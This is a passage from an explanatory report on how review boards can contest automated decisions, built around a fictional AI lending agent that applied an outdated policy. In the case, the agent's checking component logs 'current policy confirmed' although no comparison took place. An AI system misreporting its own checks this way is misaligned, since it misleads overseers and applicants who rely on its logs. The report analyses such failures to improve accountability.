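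The applicant should see whatever the panel relies on. If a supplier claims that a document contains trade secrets, the board's engineer can read it and summarise the relevant parts. The panel should not base a finding against the applicant on details the applicant had no chance to answer.

Stewart's study of 168 legal cases suggests that disclosure matters greatly when people challenge automated decisions. The cases, from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, concern decisions on matters such as jobs, credit, housing and public benefits. Success meant a favourable judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Claimants with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. In the one success without access, public and political pressure made California's benefits agency reverse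 mass account lockouts.

Good explanations did not make up for a lack of evidence. All four claimants who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. Among those with evidence, 92% to 94% succeeded, whatever the quality of the explanation.

Stewart warns that the difference between the 9% and 93% win rates almost certainly reflects selection, so it does not show that giving people evidence would raise their chance of winning by that much. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, claimants may drop a case when the evidence reveals no wrongdoing, and judges may grant access more readily when a claim looks strong. One person coded all the cases. Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same answer on access in 47, but that does not show whether someone else would have agreed. The totals differ slightly between the paper's tables.

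Another problem is that Stewart coded borderline cases as partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the measure of access partly reflects how good their case was.

All six cases against online platforms failed despite full access to the evidence, because US law protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

### A right to test the decision

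Stewart proposes a right to *counterfactual interrogation*. People would have 30 days after an adverse decision to request access to a test copy of the system. They could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their application and see whether the result changed. In an invented example, a hiring system gives Maria, aged 58, a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The difference gives her grounds for appeal, and the employer then has to justify it.

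The loan applicant could test different incomes. If the agent usually approved the application at €35,000 but not at €31,000, even though the published minimum was below €31,000, the applicant would have a strong clue that the agent was using the wrong policy. The applicant could not test the policy directly because it was not part of the application.

The agent's answers vary between runs, so the board's engineer should run each version many times. Any limit should apply to the number of versions, not the number of runs.

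Tests that change one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination that involves a combination of characteristics. Huang and Grote imagine a hiring system that rejects a woman but would interview her if she were a white man, though not if only her race or only her gender were different. With five characteristics there are 31 combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. Huang and Grote suggest that a case worker with legal and technical knowledge should help people choose their tests.

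For errors in the data, showing people their records is better than having them run tests. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because of a mistake in her debt-to-income ratio. She might run many tests without finding the mistake, but could spot it immediately in her file.

**Gaming.** One objection is that applicants could use the tests to learn how to beat the system. Stewart replies that 50 queries reveal little about a system with many inputs, and that testers have sent paired applications to US landlords since 1968 without this problem. The comparison with housing is weak, because those testers do not want the home. Fifty queries are also more than enough to find a single threshold. If the agent answered consistently, about seven queries would find a minimum income between €0 and €100,000 to the nearest €1,000. Knowing the threshold does little harm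 if the lender verifies incomes. It would do more harm in fraud detection, where Stewart would allow only licensed representatives to run tests.

Companies could also cheat, for example by making the test copy more lenient than the live system. Stewart recommends unannounced checks and penalties, and compares such cheating to emissions fraud. The board's engineer should start by checking that the test copy reproduces the original refusal.

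**Trade secrets.** Stewart's tests return results without revealing the model's internals. But Huang and Grote warn that someone who runs enough queries might reconstruct a model or infer private information from it. The risk is lower if the board's engineer runs the tests.

**Cost.** Stewart expects costs similar to those of US credit report disputes, at $5 to $10 each. This seems too low for agents, since a credit dispute mainly involves checking a record, while testing an agent may take hundreds of runs and several hours of an engineer's time. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) reply that an organisation should perhaps not automate a decision if it cannot support challenges to it. They also argue that EU data protection law may already entitle people to tests of this kind. The board can reduce the cost by testing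 only when the records leave the cause unclear.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, common explanations of a model's behaviour are not enough to overturn a decision. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. This suggests that the model makes errors about similar applications, but its decision on this one might still be right. They identify three kinds of stronger evidence:

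- *Incorrect inputs*, if correcting them would change the decision.
- *Overruling evidence*, meaning relevant facts that the system did not consider, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.
- *Conflicting models*, when other models with an equal claim to be right would decide differently.

Conflicting models are weaker evidence than the other two. Suppose the developer could have chosen any of 100 equally good models, of which 60 would refuse the applicant and 40 would approve. Whichever decision is right, a model chosen at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. This minimum equals the share of models in the smaller group, so it cannot exceed 50%. The disagreement is therefore a good reason for a person to reconsider the application, but it does not by itself show that the refusal was probably wrong.

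The loan case has a simpler ground for reversal, because the agent did not apply the lender's current policy.

### Burden and standard of proof

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. The usual standard in civil courts, "more likely than not", suits a board that mainly orders new decisions. The criminal standard would leave many wrongful refusals in place.

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence falls short. Once the applicant has shown a serious possibility of error, the lender should have to prove that it followed its rules, or that breaking them made no difference. The lender designed the log and has the records, so it can prove this much more easily than the applicant can disprove it.

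The usual remedy is a new decision, which will be another refusal if the first was justified. People with weak complaints therefore gain little from this rule, though lenders might object that it encourages them. Anyone who makes a more serious accusation, such as that the lender falsified its log, should have to prove it.

### The Post Office Horizon cases

The UK's Post Office scandal shows what can happen when people have to prove that a computer is wrong. Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, reported false shortfalls at Post Office branches. Courts convicted sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the number of convictions between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900. Parliament quashed them in May 2024.

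The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains how the law on computer evidence changed in England and Wales. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer's record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this section in 1999, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it may not have been. If there is such evidence, the side relying on the record has to prove that the computer was working correctly.

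The presumption speeds up litigation and avoids technical examinations, as Thimbleby, a computer scientist who wants computers to be better regulated, acknowledges. The ministry also notes that computer evidence is common in high-volume cases such as driving offences.

Sub-postmasters could challenge the presumption in theory, but according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, they were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to find the faults. In 2019, after 555 claimants had obtained Fujitsu's records of known errors, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls.

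It is less clear how much the presumption itself contributed to the convictions. *On Trusting Technology*, a post on the actuaries' forum GoActuary, identifies no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone expressly cited it. Courts may simply have trusted Horizon, in which case abolishing the presumption would not have been enough to protect the defendants.

The government has reviewed the presumption, but in March 2026 it was not planning to abolish it. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records peers discussing a change to the Criminal Procedure Rules that would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest such evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. The bill became law in May 2026, so anyone relying on the presumption should check the current rules.

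Other countries are stricter. According to a minister's letter described in the same debate, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, while German courts rely on a system's output only if the system has met formal test protocols. In the US, a proposed Rule 707 would require anyone offering AI output as evidence to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, according to National Law Review.

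The lender's board should not presume that a log entry is true. For the entry "current policy confirmed", the lender should have to show what the checking component compared.

### What a missing record proves

The right inference depends on why the record is missing.

| Reason | What the panel may infer |
| --- | --- |
| The lender has the record but withholds it without a legal reason | The record would probably have harmed the lender's case on that point |
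| The lender deleted it after learning of the complaint | The same, unless the lender proves that the deletion was an accident |
| The lender deleted it on schedule before the complaint | No concealment, but the lender still has the burden of proof |
| The lender never made it | No concealment, but the lender still has the burden of proof |
| A supplier refuses to provide it | No concealment by the lender, which still has the burden of proof because it could have secured the record by contract |

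Stewart would go further and presume in the affected person's favour when an organisation has not kept the model version that made the decision. The proposal draws on the legal doctrine of *spoliation*, which lets a court assume that lost evidence would have harmed the party responsible for keeping it. The presumption is reasonable for questions the old model could have answered, such as whether a different address would have led to approval. But losing the model is not evidence that the income figure was wrong, so the panel should limit any inference to questions the missing record could have answered.

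### Judging an alleged ethical violation

An applicant may complain that the agent acted unethically without being able to name a rule it broke. Suppose the lender has published the principle "we treat every applicant fairly". The panel cannot test this principle directly, but it can break the principle down into questions it can answer with evidence.

| Question | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Did the agent apply the same policy to everyone who applied that day? | Retrieval logs |
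| Did the decision depend on something irrelevant, such as the applicant's district? | Tests that change only the address |
| Could the applicant correct the income figure before the decision? | Application screens and messages |
| Did anyone with the power to reverse the refusal see the full file? | Approval screen and job descriptions |

As with a replay, the panel should decide which questions to ask, and which answers would count as a violation, before it sees the results. Both sides should be able to comment on the questions, and the board should publish them for use in later cases.

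The panel then needs to distinguish three situations:

- *A broken rule.* The agent used version 6 when the lender's procedures required version 7, whether or not this changed the outcome.
- *Harm without a broken rule.* The lender made every check it had promised, but the bureau's figure left out the applicant's second job. The applicant should get a new decision, but the lender did not behave unethically.
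- *Conduct that followed a bad rule.* Suppose the policy required two years in the same job, with no exception for people returning from parental leave. An agent that refused such a parent would have followed the policy correctly, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote it.

### Whether boards should apply only published rules

The third situation raises the question of whether a board may judge the rules themselves. The case for applying only published rules is that companies and applicants can know in advance what the board will require. Keeping to those rules also limits reviewers' discretion, which addresses the problem Stewart calls a forum without standards. Freiesleben and colleagues add that judging decisions by the decision maker's own standards is practical, because most disputes end in negotiation and a company committed to its standards should accept an argument based on them.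 They treat ethical objections to the standards as separate, but do not dismiss them.

The main argument against the restriction is that the company writes the rules and can leave out anything inconvenient. Huang and Grote would let people object when a decision depends on a characteristic that is inadmissible under the relevant moral, institutional or legal framework, and that framework could be much broader than the company's policy.

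Existing bodies take the broader approach. Meta's Oversight Board considers human rights norms as well as Meta's rules and values. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service was set up to decide what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances. In July 2025 the UK Treasury proposed narrowing this test, so that a firm that complied with the regulator's rules would count as having acted fairly.

The lender's board could reasonably compromise by basing binding orders on the law and the lender's published rules and principles, and criticising bad rules in public recommendations. A person harmed by a bad rule might then get no remedy. To reduce this risk, the lender could publish a few general principles at the outset, such as using accurate data and disregarding irrelevant characteristics, and agree that they override its detailed policies.

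### The hearing

The panel can decide most cases from documents. The engineer's report should go to both sides at least a week before the decision, so they can question the method or request another test. If the facts depend on someone's memory, the panel should offer a hearing. The employee who approved the letter could choose to give evidence.

Reviewers may want AI to help them read long traces. NAIRO (2026), the trade association for the US organisations that review health insurers' refusals, supports this but insists that a qualified person make the final determination. Its position paper allows AI to sort documents, reconstruct timelines, compare a case with guidelines, check documents for inconsistencies and prepare a first summary. NAIRO also says each case should have an audit trail and documented authority to override the AI.

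NAIRO argues that independent human judgement matters more now that insurers and patients both use AI to process or contest claims quickly. Its members sell that judgement, so they have a financial interest in the conclusion, and the paper offers no evidence that people decide more accurately than AI. A better reason for the rule is that the applicant can ask a named panel member to justify a ruling and object to that person's conflicts of interest.

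A person who only approves an AI's draft would repeat step 6 of the loan refusal. At least one panel member should therefore read the original records and note provisional findings before seeing the AI's summary. The board should also record which model and version it used, and avoid the lender's model where possible, because it may repeat the agent's mistakes.

### Reasons, remedies and appeals

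For each disputed point, a ruling should state the evidence, the finding and who had the burden of proof. It should also list what the panel could not establish, so nobody later treats an open question as settled.

Stewart lists relief for the individual, changes to the system and penalties for obstruction as possible remedies. For the loan applicant, relief could include a new decision, a correction to any credit record that mentions the refusal, and compensation. The panel should not award compensation for the lost loan until the new decision shows whether the applicant qualified, because a finding that the agent used the wrong policy does not establish that.

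The charter allows the board to order corrections, which can include finding and reopening other files affected by the same fault. An order that covered only the person who complained would leave similar errors in place. The lender has to contact the other people affected because they may not know that anything went wrong.

The three board members who were not on the panel can hear an appeal. They should reopen a case only for important new evidence, a serious procedural error or a finding that no reasonable panel could have made.

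### A specimen ruling

This ruling, like the case, is fictional. It assumes that version 7 of the policy took effect on 1 April and that the applicant has since borrowed from another lender at a higher rate.

**Lending Decisions Review Board: ruling on the refusal of 14 May**

1. **The dispute.** The applicant asks the board to set aside the refusal. The lender replies that its agent applied the lending policy and that an employee approved the letter.
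2. **Standard and burden.** The applicant has shown a serious possibility of error. The lender must therefore show that it is more likely than not that it followed its rules, or that any breach made no difference.
3. **Duty.** The lender's procedures require the agent to use the current policy. The agent used version 6 when version 7 was in force, so the lender broke its own rule.
4. **Cause.** An income of €31,000 qualifies under version 7 but not under version 6. The engineer's tests indicate that at least 87% of the agent's refusals of this application under version 6 depended on the old policy. The panel finds that the old policy probably caused this refusal.
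5. **Model and prompt.** The tests do not establish whether the model upgrade or the revised prompt contributed. The panel makes no finding on either.
6. **The check.** The log reads "current policy confirmed", but the policy library received no request from the checking component, and the lender has produced no other evidence of a comparison. The panel finds that the component probably did not check the version.
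7. **The missing name.** The log has no field for the approver's name, and the panel does not infer that the lender hid it. But the lender had to show that an authorised employee approved the refusal, and it has not done so. The approver saw only the letter, which did not reveal the error. The panel makes no finding against any employee.
8. **Income.** The panel does not need to decide whether the bureau's figure is correct, because €31,000 qualifies under version 7. The lender must verify it before deciding again.
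9. **Orders for the applicant.** Within 14 days of the applicant accepting this ruling, the lender must withdraw the refusal and correct any report of it to a credit bureau. In the same period, an employee with the full file and the authority to grant the loan must make a new decision under version 7. If the applicant qualified on 14 May, the lender must pay the extra interest on the replacement loan.
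10. **Orders for other applicants.** Within the same 14 days, the lender must stop the agent from using version 6 and identify everyone it refused under that version since 1 April. It must tell them about the error and offer each a new decision within 14 days of their reply. They may bring a case to the board within 12 months of receiving the notice.
11. **Recommendations.** The lender should record who approves each refusal and what they saw, give approvers the full file, and test whether the checking component detects an outdated policy. It must respond publicly within 60 days.
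12. **Appeal.** Either side may ask the other three members to reopen the case within 30 days, on the grounds in the board's procedure. The orders for other applicants remain in force during an appeal unless those members suspend them.

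## Checking whether the review works

The fictional ruling gave the lender 14 days to reconsider the loan and to identify everyone else it had refused under the old policy. Someone has to check that the lender did both, and whether the board helps refused applicants in general, most of whom will never complain. Six measures cover most of these checks.

| Measure | How the lender's board could calculate it |
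| --- | --- |
| Awareness and use | Share of refused applicants who know about the board, and share who go to it |
| Time to decision | Days from the complaint to the ruling, and to the remedy |
| Overturn rate | Share of reviewed refusals that the board sets aside |
| Consistency | How often two panels reach the same result on the same file |
| Compliance | Share of orders that the lender carries out in full and on time |
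| Recurrence | How often a fault returns after the lender has reported fixing it |

The best recent figures come from social media moderation and health insurance. They show how these measures work in practice, but they are not estimates of how often AI agents make mistakes.

### Awareness and use

Most people who could appeal do not. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the US government's health cover for older and disabled people, and many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance (prior authorisation). According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Only 11.5% of those denials were appealed, ranging from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Patients may have accepted the other denials, not known they could appeal, or been too ill to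 try. Only a survey could show how common each reason was.

Where appeals come from can also show who isn't using the review. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals against Meta's decisions, of which 33% came from the US and Canada and 7% from Central and South Asia. Since India has more Facebook users than any other country, many people there probably don't know about the board or can't easily use it.

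Growth in complaints is harder to interpret, because it also depends on which disputes a body accepts and whether users know it exists. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's Article 21 dispute bodies, received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025 (*Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, 2026). But between those months it had started accepting disputes about Instagram and suspended accounts. In its 2025 report, the centre complained that platforms were keeping dispute bodies "Europe's best-kept secret", so low awareness may have held down the earlier numbers.

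HateAid (2025), a German group that supports victims of online abuse, tested the complaints route between April 2024 and July 2025 by reporting illegal content to large platforms, then pursuing internal complaints and outside dispute settlement. It found serious deficiencies. The lender's board could run a cheaper test by giving volunteers sample refusal letters and timing how long they take to work out how to complain.

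### Time to decision

Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a dispute. But 72% of its decisions were defaults, which it issues in the user's favour when a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days. The average is therefore a poor measure of how long a full review takes.

An average of finished cases also leaves out the unfinished ones, so a board could improve its figure by putting off the hard cases. The lender's board should publish the median time, the time taken by the slowest tenth of cases, and the age of every open case. It should also count the days until the applicant gets a new decision, since a quick ruling helps little if the lender then waits six months to act on it.

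### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that people appealed. That rate can't be applied to all denials, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. A reversal also doesn't prove that the original denial was wrong, since KFF notes that some requests may have lacked the required documents. The insurers decided these appeals themselves, and the share they reversed ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. KFF has no figures on which denials involved AI, so the data can't be used to estimate how often AI wrongly denied care.

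An overturn rate alone is a poor measure of how often an agent is wrong. Suppose the lender's agent refuses 20,000 applications, and applicants appeal and win at the Medicare Advantage rates. They appeal 2,300 refusals and win about 1,856 of those appeals. Nobody has checked the other 17,700 refusals. If all of those were right, the agent wrongly refused 1,856 of the 20,000 applications, or about 9%. If all of them were wrong, it wrongly refused 19,556, or about 98%. Both figures assume that every appeal was decided correctly.

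A random sample narrows this range. Suppose reviewers check 400 of the unappealed refusals and find 60 wrong, which is 15%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. Applying 15% to the 17,700 unappealed refusals gives 2,655 wrong ones. Adding the 1,856 from the appeals gives 4,511, or about 23% of all refusals, with a range of roughly 19% to 26%.

The reviewers need the full files and should apply the same standard as the appeal panels. They should see appealed and unappealed cases mixed, without knowing which is which. If one person can check eight files a day at a daily rate of €800, the sample costs €40,000. A sample of 100 would cost €10,000, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The lender would have to reopen the 60 files. It would also know that it had wrongly refused about 2,600 other people, but not which ones, which is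 a strong reason to look for a shared cause.

The overturn rate also depends on which cases the body counts. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the platform decisions it could review, or 88% if its default decisions are included. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 reviewed disputes came from three campaign groups looking for hate speech that platforms had left online, so the cases were not a random sample of moderation decisions.

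*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, found against the platform in 84.4% of all concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those where it reviewed the substance. For comparison, Stieffatre of the news service Agence Europe cites European Commission figures showing that 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions users contested over two years were reversed.

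A change in the overturn rate can be just as ambiguous. If the lender's rate fell from 60% to 30%, the agent might have improved, or the lender might have started settling the strongest complaints before they reached the board. Repeating the random sample each year would help show which happened.

### Consistency between panels

Appeals Centre Europe and User Rights hear different disputes, so their different rates do not show that they apply different standards. To measure consistency, a board has to give the same file to two panels that do not know each other's answers.

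The simple agreement rate can make panels look more consistent than they are. If two panels each overturn 80% of refusals at random, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Suppose two panels with that overturn rate agree on 80 of 100 files. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 means perfect agreement. An applicant's result would depend heavily on which panel heard the case. The members should discuss the 20 files on which they disagreed and publish a rule for any type of case they keep disagreeing on.

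### Whether organisations carry out the decisions

Platforms' compliance with the non-binding rulings of Article 21 bodies varies widely. User Rights measures how often a platform ends up handling the content as the ruling recommends. Eder and colleagues report a rate of 64.9% overall, close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. User Rights also measures how often complainants get what they wanted, which was 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights and the rest for a company that sells moderation services, have an interest in platforms taking these bodies seriously.

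Neither measure shows how often the platform obeys rulings against it. The first includes rulings that confirm the platform's decision, which the platform can follow by doing nothing. The second falls whenever a complainant loses, even if the platform obeys every ruling. The lender's board should calculate the percentage of its orders against the lender that the lender carried out.

A company's failure to respond to a ruling should count as a failure to comply. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that, by the end of August 2025, Meta had carried out around half of the Appeals Centre Europe overturn decisions it had responded to, and TikTok had carried out half of the 20 it had responded to. If only answered rulings count, a company that answered 200 of 1,000 rulings and carried out 100 would score 50%, even though it had carried out 10% of all rulings. Appeals Centre Europe still does not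 get consistent data on compliance. After more than 1,000 decisions in the three campaign groups' cases, it knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

The Oversight Board says Meta has implemented, is working on or already does 74% of what the Board's non-binding recommendations have asked for since 2021. The Board's table, which covers 315 recommendations, gives about 77%. Published information shows full implementation of only 60 (19%) and partial implementation of another 47 (15%). The rest of the headline figure is work in progress and actions that Meta reports but has not proven.

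Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the figure as 80% of 326 recommendations, but this includes recommendations that Meta has only agreed to explore for feasibility. The board's table lists 12 recommendations that Meta declined after exploring their feasibility.

Results for users are better evidence than counts of accepted recommendations. After the board criticised slow responses to the outside organisations that warn Meta about harmful content, the share of cases Meta resolved within five days rose from 69% in 2022 to 81% in 2024, although the volume had quadrupled. Other changes at Meta may have contributed. For the lender, the board's engineer could similarly check the loan system for the reopened files instead of relying on the lender's statement that it had reopened them.

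### Whether the fault returns

A company can obey every order and still keep making the same mistake. The Oversight Board made elections a priority in 2024 and published a paper on moderating election content. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Board criticised Meta for a series of failures involving political accounts in the US and Brazil. This suggests a persistent weakness, but the errors may have had different causes.

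To measure how often a fault recurs, the board has to define it narrowly. "Unfair refusals" is too broad, but the engineer can search the logs of every run, including runs nobody complained about, and count the cases where the agent retrieved a lending policy that a newer version had replaced.

The engineer should also test the repaired check by placing outdated policies in a copy of the system. If the checking component catches them in all of 300 varied tests, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after *n* independent tests with no failures is roughly 3/*n*. The lender should repeat the tests after any upgrade to the model or the checking component.

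### How institutions resist

Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes, which show how organisations avoid or weaken challenges to their AI systems. A board can look for similar behaviour in its own cases.

| Response | Example | What the lender's board could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denying responsibility | Workday argued that it only supplied hiring software to employers, which a court rejected | How often the lender blames a supplier |
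| Playing down harm | Cruise at first left out key details of how its self-driving car had dragged a pedestrian | Whether records contradict the lender's first account |
| Restricting challenges | Arkansas argued that people whose home care it had cut must finish its internal process before suing | Share of complaints that the lender calls inadmissible |
| Defending the algorithm | Arkansas described its system as "much more objective" than human assessors | Whether the lender cites general accuracy instead of evidence about the case |
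| Hiding how it works | Idaho called the formula for its disability care budgets a trade secret | Share of record requests that the lender refuses or answers late |
| Conceding a little or delaying | Amazon appealed against fines and continued the disputed practices meanwhile | Number and age of overdue orders |

Many of the victories were partial or did not last. Arkansas restored some benefits but resisted an audit. In Idaho, the trade secret claim led the claimants to argue instead that the state had given them no fair chance to contest the cuts. They won a settlement in 2017 requiring a new system, but the state had still not finished it in 2026. Pi and colleagues also found that systems an organisation had abandoned could reappear elsewhere.

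Other disputes ended within a year, including those over the UK's A-level algorithm and Stanford University's system for allocating Covid vaccines. In these cases the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the institution could easily switch to an alternative. The invented loan refusal is similar, because replacing one policy document takes little work. The lender would probably resist for much longer if it were ordered to redesign its approval process. Pi and colleagues recommend treating enforcement as a separate stage. A board can do this by keeping a case open until someone has verified the remedy.

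### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for staff to check. Pi and colleagues note that the model treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who checked these claims were not told why the model had given the claims high scores.

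If parents had not paid part of their own contribution, or could not document it, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Parents could object and go to court, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this all-or-nothing approach. Anyone who judged the system by its overturn rate during those years could have concluded that the authority was usually right.

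Other forms of review were also slow. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but the authority paid only after an official committee also criticised it in late 2019. Some parents who requested their files received pages almost entirely blacked out. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. Many families then waited years for full compensation.

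The algorithm was only part of the cause. It affected whom officials investigated, but the harsh repayment rule came from the law and how the authority and courts interpreted it. The case of the 232 families began with a human investigation of a childcare agency. A board that tested only the algorithm might have removed nationality from its inputs and left the repayment rule in place.

### Whether reviewers defer to the machine

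Organisations often defend an algorithm by saying that people are free to reject its advice, as UnitedHealth did when patients challenged its care decisions. This defence holds only if people do reject bad advice. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's *Automation Bias* (2012), a review of research mainly on medical software, found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Experience helps reviewers catch wrong AI suggestions, but even experienced reviewers miss many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

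But people may not defer to machines more than to other people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), including one with 1,345 civil servants soon after the benefits scandal. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more often than a human expert's. The scandal may have made the civil servants unusually cautious.

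Reviewers can also catch a machine's errors when they have other information. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a US child welfare hotline where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. They could consult the caller's account and the family's records, whereas the approver at step 6 of the loan refusal had only the letter.

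A careful reviewer will usually agree with an agent that is usually right, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that reviewers are deferring to the agent. To check, the lender could add 40 letters with known errors to a test queue. If approvers stop only 6 of them when they see the letter alone but 30 when they have the full file, the main problem is the approval screen. The board should test its own members in the same way if they use AI summaries of the evidence.

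### Signs that a board has become a formality

Abiri argues that a credible second review needs published timelines, access for reviewers, and remedies that correct both the outcome and the rules. A review board may provide none of these even if its charter is impressive.

A high overturn rate does not mean that the review protects people. In account suspension disputes at Appeals Centre Europe, users usually win by default because the platform has not sent the content. In those cases nobody has reviewed the suspension and the platform does not have to lift it, and the centre hears from frustrated users every week. In the Dutch courts, by contrast, parents got a full hearing, but the judges accepted the rule that was harming them.

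For the lender's board, the following would be serious warning signs:

- few refused applicants know that the board exists;
- panels often decide without the policy version or the full context;
- random samples keep finding wrongful refusals, while the board upholds almost everything it reviews;
- the lender carries out cheap orders and leaves expensive ones overdue;
- the same fault returns after the lender has reported fixing it;
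- panels miss most of the errors in test files.

One bad result may have an innocent explanation, such as a change of staff. The board should therefore set its thresholds before hearing its first case, and the outside committee that appoints its members should hire an auditor to check each year whether the board meets them. If the board fails two years running, the lender should have to say so in its refusal letters and direct applicants to the ombudsman or the courts. Otherwise, applicants might miss the deadline for an effective remedy while waiting for a worthless ruling.
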